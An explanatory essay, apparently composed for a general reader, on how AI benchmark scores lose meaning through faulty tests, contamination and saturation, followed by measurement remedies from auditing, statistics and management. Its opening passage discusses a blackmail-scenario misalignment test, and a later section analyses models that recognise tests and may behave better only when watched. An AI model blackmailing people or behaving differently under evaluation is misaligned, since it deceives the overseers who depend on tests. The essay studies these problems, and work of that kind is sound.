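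Both models score 1%, but the score is weaker evidence of general good behaviour for the model trained on near-copies of the test. That model would get a low score whether or not it behaved well elsewhere. The other model was trained on advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives its opinion. Its low score is harder to explain unless something more general has changed. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test's own kind of case can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment", which can happen even if the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't get worse.

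Even for the advice examples, the test isn't fully independent, because the researchers tried many sets of examples and used the test to see which worked. The best result is therefore partly due to selection. The audit is better evidence that the advice examples work because it covers situations unlike those in the test.

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference, because Opus 4.5 also scored zero. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the training caused the difference.

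## What do AI benchmark scores still tell us once developers aim at them?

Companies that launch an AI model usually publish its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Customers use these scores to compare products, so developers have a strong reason to raise them. Some of the best evidence of how this affects the scores comes from two programming benchmarks. OpenAI had recommended both to other developers, but withdrew its support for both within a five-month period in 2026.

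### Unfair tests among the last failures

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each begins with a real bug report or request for a change. The model gets this description and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the changes solve it without breaking anything else, and the model gets credit only if every test passes.

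Some of the problems were impossible to solve fairly, for instance because the tests demanded something the description didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

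The company audited 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often the tests were too narrow. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it uses another name. Other tests were too broad. For example, one set checks the fixes for three bugs when the description covers only one.

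The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500. Their faults were there from the start, so they didn't result from developers aiming at the score, but they matter more as models improve. A model that scores 40% fails 300 problems, of which at most 27% can be faulty. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, of which up to 86% can be faulty, so its remaining failures may be due more to flaws in the tests than to the model's limitations.

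In June 2026, Tech Jack Solutions listed an independent score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that score, the model failed only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. A good programmer could guess some of the unstated requirements from the way the rest of the project is written. A model could also meet them if it had seen the original solution.

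### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions end up in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat. For example, the SWE-bench solutions are public, and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed that its model GPT-5.2 might be relying on memory when it solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For example, one set of hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had a parameter of that name.

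OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and could change its approach as it went, while a separate model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some solutions or the exact wording of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification code to produce the corrected line.

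These answers are strong evidence of exposure, but they don't show how much exposure raised the scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by disguising the projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the software did. For example, a group of functions called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. A model that reasons about the code should do about as well as before, while one that relies on memory should do worse.

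When Chen and colleagues disguised the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the four models they tested scored between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points lower. Changing the names lowered scores the most. The disguise might have made the problems harder, so they also applied it to problems that programmers had reported after the models' release. The models took more steps on these, but solved as many as they did without the disguise.

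The models' losses differed by up to 8.4 points, which is more than the best score had risen in six months. Contamination can therefore affect the ranking as well as inflate the scores, so a small lead on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of greater ability. The experiment used smaller models, so the losses could be different for the leading ones. Some of the lost advantage is still useful to certain users, such as a programmer who works on Django, one of the projects in the benchmark, and benefits from a model that already knows it well. A company with private code doesn't get that benefit.

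Other checks look for signs of copying in a model's answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions, because a memorised solution should come out the same each time. But the solutions could also match because the problem has only one natural solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared tests written by AI agents with the reference answers for a different benchmark, and found that they typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model could still remember the main idea and write it differently.

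### The replacement lasted five months

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released the previous September. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed it to resist contamination. They took its public problems from projects whose licences create legal obstacles to using the code in commercial training data, and based another 276 problems on private code bought from start-ups. They also held back 858 problems to check later whether models had become too closely fitted to the public ones. The problems were harder too, with reference solutions that changed an average of 107 lines across four files.

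The best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5, which was already available when the benchmark came out, so some of this rise probably came from changes to the software around the models and the limits on their attempts.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, publishing the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents investigated these under human supervision, and OpenAI classed 200 as broken. A separate review by software engineers found 249 broken problems. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

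These faults could push a score in either direction. Some tests rejected correct patches, while others checked so little that incomplete patches could pass. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 problems, so it passed at least 56 of the 200 that OpenAI classed as broken. We therefore can't read its score as the share of sound problems it solved. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each problem, so outsiders can't exclude the broken problems and recalculate the scores.

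The precautions against contamination had helped at first. In February OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. By April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI was attaching a warning about memorisation to its own SWE-Bench Pro score. A model may also be able to find the answer without having memorised it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific AI model, says the model's developers altered the official test environment to stop agents finding the solutions in the project's version history.

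### Saturation

Even without contamination or faulty tests, a benchmark can also stop distinguishing the best models because they have all become good at its tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that score, the paper calls it stagnation. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

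To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. SE is the standard error of the difference, which is smaller when the benchmark has more tasks. Benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of tasks.

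Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and its best and fifth-best models score 81% and 76%. Its index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation, but it would be only 0.02 with the actual number of tasks. When they recalculated the index this way for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking by saturation changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

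Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Privacy mainly protects against contamination, which this index doesn't measure. Even a secret test will saturate if every leading model learns to do its tasks.

Older benchmarks were saturated more often (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but this trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against the same tasks brings the top scores together. Genuine progress would have the same effect, and they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Of the three problems, then, only contamination clearly comes from exposure to the benchmark. The faulty tests were faulty before any model took them, and saturation may result from the progress developers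 wanted.

A saturated benchmark can still separate the leading models from much weaker ones, just as the employer's test separated the top 1% of applicants from the rest, but it can no longer rank the leaders. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when a benchmark is both saturated and contaminated, most of the remaining information is in the few tasks that are still difficult and that models haven't seen. An overall average obscures the results on those tasks because easy and familiar tasks greatly outnumber them.

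### Do the rankings survive?

Inflated scores may still rank models correctly. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt says this is why benchmarks worked for so long despite breaking the rules of statistics. Those rules require researchers to keep test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and reused it repeatedly. However, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

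His main evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a deliberately different collection that matched ImageNet only in size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues made a new set of test photographs for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

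These results are good evidence that years of competition on ImageNet produced real improvements, but weaker evidence about today's language models. The ImageNot experiment trained each design from scratch on the same data, whereas language models come already trained on different and largely undisclosed data. Hardt accepts that a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests training every model on the same set of test-like examples before comparing them, to even out that preparation.

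Hardt gives a second reason why the stability of ImageNet rankings doesn't carry over. Language-model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can then change the order of the strongest. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's places across five tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two, so A wins with a total of 7 to B's 8. Then model C is added. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, but second, ahead of A, on the other two. A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

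Models score much lower on the private part of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, than on the public part. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public problems and 9.1% on private code from start-ups, while GPT-5 scored 41.8% and 15.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of commercial code. A gap would also appear if the models had seen the public problems in training, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

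Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports six models' scores on the old and new versions of a programming benchmark. Cognition, which makes an AI programming agent, added larger tasks and stricter marking to the new version.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
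| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Five of the models kept their order, while SWE-2 fell from third place to last. It may have been unusually well prepared for the old tasks or unusually bad at large ones, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The new version also separates the models better. The last three in the table were within 0.6 points of each other on the old version and are 4.3 points apart on the new one.

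### When the order isn't enough

Some uses of benchmark scores depend on how far apart models are as well as their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell from January 2025 to July 2026. The average listed price rose slightly, but customers got much better models. Zhu measured this improvement by combining 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability, with ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones.

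Zhu then looked for signs of contamination in these ten benchmarks, such as models from some years scoring higher than their overall capability would predict. Zhu could check nine of them and flagged six. Removing the six left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it made the estimated fall in prices smaller, by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's capability.

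| Method | Fall in price per year, all ten benchmarks | Without the six flagged benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Treat each capability estimate as exact | 59% | 32% |
| Correct for error in the estimates | 53% | 30% |
| Draw repeatedly from the range of plausible values | 40% | 29% |

The first two changes are 0.51 and 0.40 on the logarithmic scale Zhu uses, too large to be due to chance. The third, 0.17, could be due to chance, and it came from the method Zhu had chosen in advance, so the evidence for a large effect isn't conclusive.

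A ranking can stay the same while the price estimate changes, because a ranking ignores the distances between models. If three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 1, 2 and 5 on another, their order is the same, but the third model's lead over the second is 1 on the first scale and 3 on the other. In Zhu's first method, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the price difference associated with a given difference in capability. As models improved, the adjusted price therefore fell more slowly.

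The correlation of 0.998 is also less reassuring than it looks. The models differ so much in strength that the correlation can stay high even if several of the leaders change places, and the two rankings share most of their underlying scores. The flags don't prove contamination, because models from different years differ in more than their training data.

### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

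Koyejo thinks people who defend benchmarks and people who attack them are often discussing different uses of the same number. A developer uses a benchmark to find out whether a change has made a model better, which requires only that the score move in the right direction. A regulator or customer may want to know whether the model is good enough for a particular job, and for that the score itself has to indicate how well the model performs in use.

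A misleading score also harms different people depending on who relies on it. A developer who follows one wastes a round of training, but if a customer or regulator trusts one, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A company can try a model on a small scale before relying on it, but regulators often have to decide from public evidence before anyone uses the system. Developers will also optimise for whatever threshold regulators set.

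The distinction explains how SWE-bench Verified could be useful in 2024 and still be a poor basis for buying decisions. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% and reorganises a team around the model. Even with perfect tests and no contamination, the 70% would apply to bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and the director's own bugs may be different. Contamination weakens the inference further, because the model can't have memorised solutions to bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

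But by 2026 SWE-bench Verified had also become a poor guide to how the leading models ranked, because faulty tests and uneven contamination could account for the small differences between their scores. Koyejo accepts that targeting a benchmark can make its ranking wrong, and says that we need evidence for each benchmark before trusting its ranking. Because models improve quickly, that evidence can soon be out of date.

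### Models that suspect a test

A certificate is also reliable only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test, which is less certain if the model can tell the two apart. Some AI models now write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, particularly in tests of behaviour, which can seem contrived. GPT-5.2 did something similar when it wrote that "hidden tests will check new behavior" while adding the `edit_only` parameter. It was trying to satisfy the tests as well as the description, and in ordinary use there may be no such tests.

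Volkswagen's software cut emissions only when it detected the official test, so the results did not show how much the cars emitted on the road. An AI model may learn during training to recognise tests, without anyone programming it to do so.

Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test, while an unsafe model always passes when it detects the test but only 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the unsafe model never detects the test, a pass is ten times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. That ratio falls to 1.8 if the unsafe model detects the test half the time, and to 1.1 if it does so 90% of the time. The unsafe model passes more often even though its behaviour in use hasn't improved, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety. A failure is still strong evidence that a model is unsafe, because the safe model never fails.

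A model saying that it suspects a test is not itself evidence that the model is unsafe. A well-behaved model may also notice that a scenario is artificial, and it would act the same way regardless. Suspicion weakens the test only to the extent that it might change what the model does, and people can't tell from the pass rate whether it did.

Researchers can compare how a model behaves when it writes that it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. If it behaves worse when it mentions no suspicion, they have good reason to distrust its overall score. If it behaves equally well in both cases, the result is only modestly reassuring, because a model may suspect a test without writing so. Training a model to stop mentioning its suspicions would make this problem worse, because it would mention them less often even if it still suspected tests just as often. Researchers would then lose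 one of the few signs that a good score might not carry over to ordinary use.

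## How can a number guide decisions and stay informative?

Schools, factories and laboratories still need numbers, even though people might game them. In *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, a Commoncog essay for people who run businesses, Cedric Chin objects that the law describes a problem without telling anyone how to solve it. He prefers a list, which the statistician Donald Wheeler credits to Brian Joiner, of three things people can do under pressure to meet a target. They can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. The list comes from the tradition of W. Edwards Deming, who taught companies to improve quality by studying how their processes vary.

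Suppose a factory has to make 10,000 widgets a month. In a good month, the manager may hold back the surplus to count towards the next month, which distorts the system. In a bad month, the manager may run finished widgets from the warehouse past the counting machine again, which distorts the data. Wheeler thinks it is always easier to distort the system or the data than to improve the process, because comparing output with a target doesn't show how the factory works. The Commoncog essay concludes that companies should make both kinds of distortion difficult and give staff enough time and freedom to improve the process.

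This is better advice than the proverb because managers can often change which response is easiest. But it only covers what people do under pressure. Other remedies are needed for cases like the employer's test, which lost information among the top 1% of applicants even though nobody distorted anything, and the honest scientist, who can tune a model to the expected answer without noticing.

### Checks that nobody can prepare for

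In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Of every 100 plants, 93 therefore passed, and at least 52 of those (59 minus 7) were over the limit. A pass lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

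For some of the plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, according to 3ie (2019), which supports evaluations of development programmes. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the reports, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants responded by polluting less. Because the experiment changed several things together, its results don't show how much the random checks achieved by themselves.

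Random checks can take little work, because their accuracy depends mainly on how many cases the checker inspects and hardly at all on the total number. The manager of the factory with the altered gauge could send a mechanic to 30 machines picked at random from those marked "OK". About 3 would be faulty if the operator had changed no readings, and about 11 if the operator had changed half the "fault" readings. The operator can't avoid detection by leaving certain machines' readings alone without knowing which machines the mechanic will visit.

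A second measure also works as a check if nobody gains from raising it. It stops working as well once someone attaches rewards to it. If a state paid schools for results on the low-stakes national test, teachers would soon prepare pupils for that test too. Who does the checking also matters. At Amazon, the finance department certifies the figures for a weekly business review, and senior executives told finance staff to have "no skin in the game" beyond reporting what they found. These staff still work for the company, so they are less independent than an outside agency.

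### Revealing less about held-out data

Machine-learning researchers use held-out data as an independent check on their models, but each use weakens that independence. A model's score on held-out data is a fair estimate of its performance if the developers chose the model without using those data. If they change the model after seeing its score and test it again, the new model depends partly on the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of process, called adaptive data analysis, in which each step depends on earlier results from the same data. The usual corrections for testing many hypotheses don't apply, because they assume that the analyst listed the hypotheses before seeing any results.

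One remedy is to tell developers less about the held-out data. If everything they have learned from it fits into k bits, that information can have led them to at most 2ᵏ different models. A badly misleading score is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be for a model chosen in advance. On a test with 4,000 items, a model chosen in advance has at most about a four-in-a-billion chance of a score that is off by 5 percentage points or more. Ten yes-or-no answers about the data give developers at most 10 bits, which raises that limit to about four in a million. But a single score reported to five decimal places can contain up to 17 bits.

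Dwork and colleagues developed a method called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar method for competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a team its new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the team sees its previous best again.

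They tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A competitor repeatedly submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission does slightly better than chance on the scored questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 scored questions, the combined answers should get about 61% of the scored questions right, but still only about 50% of any others. The attack greatly inflated scores on a leaderboard that used Kaggle's ordinary scoring. On the Ladder, it gained no more than would be expected from picking the luckiest random submission.

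Ordinary competitors may do much less damage. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting to the public leaderboard, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. They suggest that people who use held-out data only to check whether a new model is well above their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule. However, teams using the Ladder don't find out about small but real improvements. It also protects less well against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

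### How much can choosing the best score inflate it?

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use mutual information to limit how misleading a reported result can be on average:

average error in the reported score ≤ σ × √(2 × I)

Here σ describes how much each score varies by chance, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's choice of which score to report and the scores. If the analyst made the choice in advance, I is zero and the reported score is right on average. The possible error grows as the choice depends more on chance variation in the scores.

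Suppose a developer tests 1,000 submissions on the same 500 items and reports the best score.

1. Each item is either right or wrong, so chance variation in a submission's score has a σ of at most 0.5 / √500, or 2.24 percentage points.
2. The choice is among 1,000 submissions, so I is at most the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.91 nats.
3. The best score is therefore too high by at most 2.24 × √(2 × 6.91), or about 8.3 percentage points, on average.

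This limit is close to what could happen. If all 1,000 submissions were equally good, got half the items right and made unrelated errors, the best score would be about 7 points too high on average. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Submissions tested | Limit with 500 items | Limit with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 8.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 3.7 points |

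Making the test ten times longer reduces the limit more than cutting the number of submissions from a million to a thousand.

The error is usually smaller if one submission is much better than the rest, because it would win on almost any set of items. A developer can also make the choice depend less on lucky scores by picking at random from the best 100 of the 1,000 submissions. This lowers the limit to 4.8 points, but the developer may pass over the best model. In Russo and Zou's simulations, adding randomness to the selection greatly reduced the error, but it also meant that fewer real effects were found when those effects were of moderate size.

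### Giving a score less weight than it deserves

If the people being measured can game a score, a decision-maker can discourage them by giving the score less weight. Frankel and Kartik worked out how much less. Suppose a college awards scholarships according to an exam score, and wants each award to match the student's quality. Let b be the amount by which the award rises for each extra point. This plays the part of the stakes in their earlier model, so

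score = quality + b × gaming ability

award = b × score + a constant

If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error in the awards, with the best constant, is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

| Weight on the score (b) | Share of score variation due to quality | Average squared error |
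|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

Before the college used the exam, nobody gamed it and the score equalled quality. A college that relied on this old relationship would set the weight b at 1 and do no better than if it ignored the scores. If it then repeatedly re-estimated which weight best predicts quality from the scores, while students kept adjusting to the new rule, b would settle at 0.68, where the new estimate matches the weight already in use.

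But the college can do better by choosing a weight of 0.59. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores the college receives, so lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

The college has to commit to the weight of 0.59 in advance. Once students have taken the exam expecting that weight, the most accurate weight for their scores would be 0.74, and switching to it would cut the college's error to 0.26. But future students would expect the switch and game more, so if the college kept using 0.74, its error would rise to 0.37. To avoid the temptation, it might publish a formula that it can't easily change, because a promise won't reduce gaming unless students believe it.

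In this example, committing to a lower weight reduces the error by only 9%. Frankel and Kartik show that the benefit can be much larger when weaker candidates are better at gaming. But a college with many competitors may be unable to keep the weight low, because its rivals can make better choices by giving the scores their full weight. An agreement among colleges or a government rule could solve this. A college may also do better to raise the weight if it values gaming ability or wants to encourage students to work hard. A decision-maker with several measures should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For example, a lender might rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they are using now.

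Another way to weaken the incentive is to reward people for reaching a standard, with nothing extra for exceeding it. For example, a bonus for reaching a sales target gives salespeople less reason to pester customers than a reward for every sale (Manheim, 2023, *Building less-flawed metrics*). However, a threshold can concentrate gaming among people who are close to it. Gujarat's auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit.

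### Hiding and changing the measure

People find it harder to game a measure they can't predict, as Koretz noted of school tests. Manheim suggests keeping measures secret, or choosing the measures or their weights either at random or after people have acted.

In the earlier model of gaming, half the variance in scores came from gaming when the stakes were 2. Suppose a university has ten equally good measures and will pick one at random after pupils have prepared. An extra point on any one measure is then worth only a tenth as much on average, so pupils add a tenth as many points to it. The variance due to gaming falls to a hundredth of what it was, and quality accounts for 99% of the total. This works only if each measure takes separate effort to game. If pupils can raise all ten by copying a neighbour's answers, they have as much reason to cheat as before.

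Secrecy and randomness can seem unfair, and people learn less about how to improve if they don't know what counts. Secret measures also tend to become known with repeated use, because people can see who gets rewarded. Evaluators who choose a measure afterwards may favour their friends, so Manheim recommends explaining the selection process in advance or giving the choice to an uninvolved third party. Hiding a measure also can't prevent saturation, and private AI benchmarks can still saturate.

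Organisations can also replace measures regularly. But a measure that stays at a good level can still reveal a failure, like the thermometer in the heated cabin. One reader of the Commoncog essay therefore went too far in arguing that every measure eventually stops helping with decisions, and that a measure which has stopped improving provides no new information. Changing a measure also makes results harder to compare over time. A school that uses a new test every year can't easily tell whether its pupils are doing better than last year's.

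### Blinding the analyst

Scientists can also hide a result from themselves. Particle physicists often add a secret number to the quantity they are measuring, or hide the part of the data where a new particle would appear. They reveal the result only after settling on a method of analysis. Until then, they can still check that the equipment works and that different parts of the data agree.

Blinding prevents researchers from tuning the analysis to an expected answer, for instance by looking for errors only until the result matches the accepted value. A blinded team can't decide when to stop looking based on whether the result matches, so a match is better evidence that the accepted value is right. In Russo and Zou's terms, the choice of method then carries no information about the chance error in the result.

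Analysts can sometimes get this benefit without hiding everything. Suppose researchers choose which of many substances in patients' blood to study by how much their levels vary in a sample, then use the same sample to estimate the average level of a chosen substance. If the levels follow a bell curve, the sample's average and variation are independent, so this choice doesn't bias the estimated average.

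Blinding can't help if the analysts already know the data, as climate modellers know the temperature record. It can also hide an absurd result that would have alerted the team to a mistake. If the team finds a mistake after revealing the result, it has to correct the analysis knowing how each correction will change the answer.

### Targeting the outcome itself

In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies says he thinks many organisations could avoid the problem if managers specified the output they want and the resources available, then let the people doing the work decide how to do it. The approach comes from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist. On this view, gaming is often a way for staff to work around a manager who interferes too much.

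Amazon's early attempts to expand beyond books show the danger of targeting an intermediate measure. According to a book by two former executives, quoted in the Commoncog essay, the company wanted a better selection of products and told its retail teams to create more product pages. The teams added pages rapidly, but sales didn't rise, and goods that few people wanted took up warehouse space. Amazon then measured page views, and later the percentage of views for which the product was in stock. The final version of the measure also required the product to be ready for two-day delivery.

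Davies might have told the teams to increase sales within a budget and left the rest to them. Amazon kept using intermediate targets because no team can raise sales directly. Its leaders compared those targets with sales every week and changed them when the two stopped moving together. This seems a sensible compromise when staff need more guidance than a final outcome gives them. The evidence is an account by insiders at one successful company, so we can't tell how much the method contributed to its success.

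Targeting the outcome is impossible when nobody can observe it in time. A school may want its pupils to become good citizens and lead satisfying lives, but it would have to wait decades to find out whether they did. When the people in charge disagree about what they want, Manheim points out, there may be no measure that fits all their goals. A reader of *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* notes that officials could lower even the count of smallpox cases, one of Davies's own examples, by testing fewer people. For a similar reason, a central bank with an inflation target shouldn't compile the inflation statistics.

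Davies accepts that very few managers can rely on completely trustworthy staff. When managers have to use indirect measures, he recommends using several overlapping ones, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than punish. An investigation does little harm to a department that is working well, so the department has less reason to game the figure than if the figure determined its budget.

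### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

The remedies differ in which of the five mechanisms they treat.

| Remedy | Helps with | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks or an unrewarded second measure | Setting and gaming, and exposing errors from tuning and selection | Feedback control, except by revealing a faulty sensor |
| Revealing less about held-out data | Tuning and selection | Setting, or gaming by someone who already has the answers |
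| Committing to a lower weight | Gaming, and the incentive to set readings | Selection, or honest tuning to an expected answer |
| Hiding or changing the measure | Gaming | Setting by someone who can alter any record, or selection |
| Blinding the analyst | Tuning to an expected answer | Gaming or setting by the people who supply the data |
| Targeting the outcome | Gaming of intermediate measures | Setting of the outcome's own record, or selection |

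A company that uses a number to pick the best performer needs fresh data to evaluate that performer, even when the number measures exactly what the company wants. If Amazon rewarded the team with the highest sales, it would need that team's sales from a later period to judge how much of the result was luck.

None of these remedies restores the variation that feedback control removes, which matters when a company decides which intermediate measures to keep. According to the Commoncog essay, Amazon's leaders drop a measure if it has no relationship with the outcome they want. But suppose a team holds more webinars whenever demand weakens, and the webinars work well enough to keep sales steady. The number of webinars will then have no correlation with sales, like the accelerator pedal in Rowe's car, and the company may abandon the webinars even though they work.

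When a reader asked how Amazon avoids mistaking correlation for causation, Chin replied on the Commoncog forum that a rough idea of the causes is often enough. Managers can get a rough idea by pushing a measure up, or leaving it alone, for a few weeks and watching the outcome. Choosing those weeks without regard to demand, for instance by tossing a coin, avoids the problem with the webinars.
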